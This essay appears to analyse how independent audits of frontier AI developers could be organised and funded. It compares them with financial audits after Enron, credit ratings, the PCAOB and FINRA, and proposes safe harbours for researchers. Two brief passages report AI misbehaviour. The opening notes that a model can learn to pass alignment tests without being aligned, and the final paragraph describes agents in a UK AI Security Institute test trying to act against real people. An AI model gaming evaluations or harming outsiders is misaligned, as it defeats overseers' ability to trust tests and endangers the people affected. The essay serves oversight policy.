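The harder problem is that checks can give false reassurance. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that "verifying" and "auditing" are premature for loss-of-control risk. She says that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove, and that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned in training how to pass such tests without being aligned. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, considers auditing a worthwhile goal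 but argues that the field can't develop standards while it has to rely on opaque judgments.

She is right about verdicts on overall risk. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that no one can test a model in every situation it might meet. It also found that models with better scores on one test tended to behave better in real use, which makes the results useful for comparing models but falls far short of certifying that a model is safe.

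The objection is weaker against audits of facts, because an auditor can check whether a monitor was on in July, whether staff ran the tests they described and whether the company reported an incident. Auditors could start with these questions while researchers work on the rest. Auditors would need to keep their factual findings separate from their other conclusions, because a headline that a company "passed its audit" will not include the assurance level.

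### Company audits before and after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts in separate entities it controlled. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing much more than the audit fee if it audited Enron harshly.

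Around the time Enron collapsed, accountants largely supervised themselves. The big firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen's quality controls a favourable review.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring auditors. The partner in charge of an audit must change every five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Listed companies fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its standards.

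The reforms did not end misconduct. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because its staff had used stolen lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists let them tidy up those audits before the inspections. An AI developer that knew which logs an auditor would sample could likewise tidy up those logs beforehand.

Much of the reform applies to AI. The ban on consulting is relevant to Accenture, which assesses Anthropic while doing much more business with it. It's less clear that spreading an assessor's income over many clients would be enough, although Brundage and colleagues recommend it at AAL-2. Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on it much more than the firm did, and their judgment shaped the audit.

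Financial audit methods carry over less well to AI. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as a debt, and they can ask a bank whether a company has the cash it claims. AI has no agreed rules for what counts as an acceptable risk. An auditor can sometimes confirm an incident with a victim, but no outside institution keeps its own records of what a model did during training.

### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

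A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Until around 1970, investors usually bought ratings from agencies such as Moody's. The agencies then began charging the companies and banks whose debt they rated. A borrower could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one that gave the best rating.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, the credit rating agencies gave their top grade to huge numbers of securities backed by risky mortgages. According to the official US inquiry, 83% of those that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The conflict of interest was part of the reason, but the agencies' statistical models also greatly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. An agency without that conflict would have made the same mistake with the same models.

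AI developers could also shop for a lenient assessor, and assessors could all rely on the same faulty test. Shopping may be more dangerous in AI because there are so few clients. An assessor with five equally large clients would lose 20% of its income if one left, compared with 0.2% for an assessor with 500.

Investors can work out which credit rating agencies were reliable by comparing thousands of old ratings with what borrowers later repaid. Catastrophes caused by AI will hopefully be too rare to provide a similar record for AI audits. Inspectors would have to judge an AI audit by the quality of its evidence and reasoning, and by whether it missed smaller incidents that came to light later.

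### Ways to pay assessors

Each way of paying assessors reduces some conflicts of interest and creates others.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Quick to arrange | The assessor may fear losing a client |
| Donors | The developer can't cut off the fee | Donors can stop giving, and may have ties to the industry |
| All developers, through a compulsory levy | No single developer can reward a kind report | Needs a law or binding agreement |
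| Government | Can fund checks that no company wants | Depends on budgets and politics |
| Insurers or investors | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may ignore harm they don't have to pay for |

Donors can provide substantial sums. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, seven times the annual allocation of the US government's centre. Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, although it did not veto the review or remove anything from it.

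A levy on developers would be the best long-term arrangement, provided a neutral body chose the assessors. If developers paid into a common fund but still chose their own assessors, they could keep looking for lenient ones. In 2010, the Senate backed a similar plan for credit ratings, in which a board would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law asked the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it. AI companies that benefit from choosing their assessors would probably resist such a plan too.

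The levy would need to raise a modest amount. If five leading developers each needed an audit costing $5 million a year, the total would be $25 million a year.

Insurance could create another incentive. Some insurers already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies because they can't estimate the risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buy only from frontier developers that have explicit cover for AI risks. Insurers might then insist on audits. This would work better for ordinary losses than for catastrophes that exceed what any insurer could pay.

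### Who would inspect the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. There would be several tiers of accreditation and certificates for specialities, so a small biosecurity group could qualify to check for biological risks without auditing a whole company.

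Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body would instead be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The PCAOB mainly inspects auditors, while FINRA examines its member companies directly. FINRA's members pay for it, but it has power over them because American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. A voluntary AI body would lack that power, since a developer could leave when it disliked a finding.

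FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business largely outside FINRA's jurisdiction. An AI standards body that tested only public releases could similarly miss problems in internal models. The two proposals are compatible, since a body like FINRA could set rules for developers while one like the PCAOB inspected their auditors.

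Neither body would be much use without enough experts. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's embedded team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell still welcomes the arrangement, but regards it as a pilot.

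He is right that six people can't examine everything, although they can do useful work on a few narrow questions. Larger teams could combine specialists from several organisations and use AI to search records, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack, with some loss of reliability. Recruiting people who are both expert and independent will be harder, because many of the best candidates work for developers. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before anyone moves between the industry and auditing. A long wait would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink an already small pool. A sensible compromise would be to hire people from developers quickly but keep them off audits of their former employers.

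Audits could also turn into box-ticking. thezvi argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that people determined to game a set of rules will always find a way. He quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, as saying that the problem goes deeper than "specific rules or new laws" and lies in companies' culture.

Auditors can make audits harder to game by choosing their own tests, changing what they examine without warning and asking staff how decisions are really made. They can't give a company a good safety culture, but they may notice problems that a checklist would miss. For example, the written policy may require a safety team to approve each release, while the team's members say that they learn of releases from the news.

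### Protection for outside researchers

Accredited auditors will not find everything, and independent researchers often discover flaws by attacking public models. These attacks can break a company's terms of use, and the company could close the researcher's account or sue. Researchers may sometimes worry about anti-hacking laws too. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and not all AI safety research is about security.

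Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create "safe harbours", rules that protect researchers who follow established good practice. Researchers might, for instance, have to use test accounts, avoid other people's data and give the company time to fix a dangerous flaw before describing it publicly. The company could still act against criminals who only claimed to be researchers. The rules would also need to stop the company from closing accounts in retaliation, because researchers who lose access can't run their tests, even if they have the right to publish.

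A legal safe harbour for researchers who test AI models should not cover every kind of harm. In July 2026, agents in a UK AI Security Institute test tried to act against real people and organisations. If they had succeeded and the law had fully excused the testers, the victims might have had nobody to hold responsible. Brundage and colleagues call this a liability gap. A safe harbour can avoid it by stopping developers from suing researchers for testing their models, while still letting other people claim compensation for damage the tests cause.
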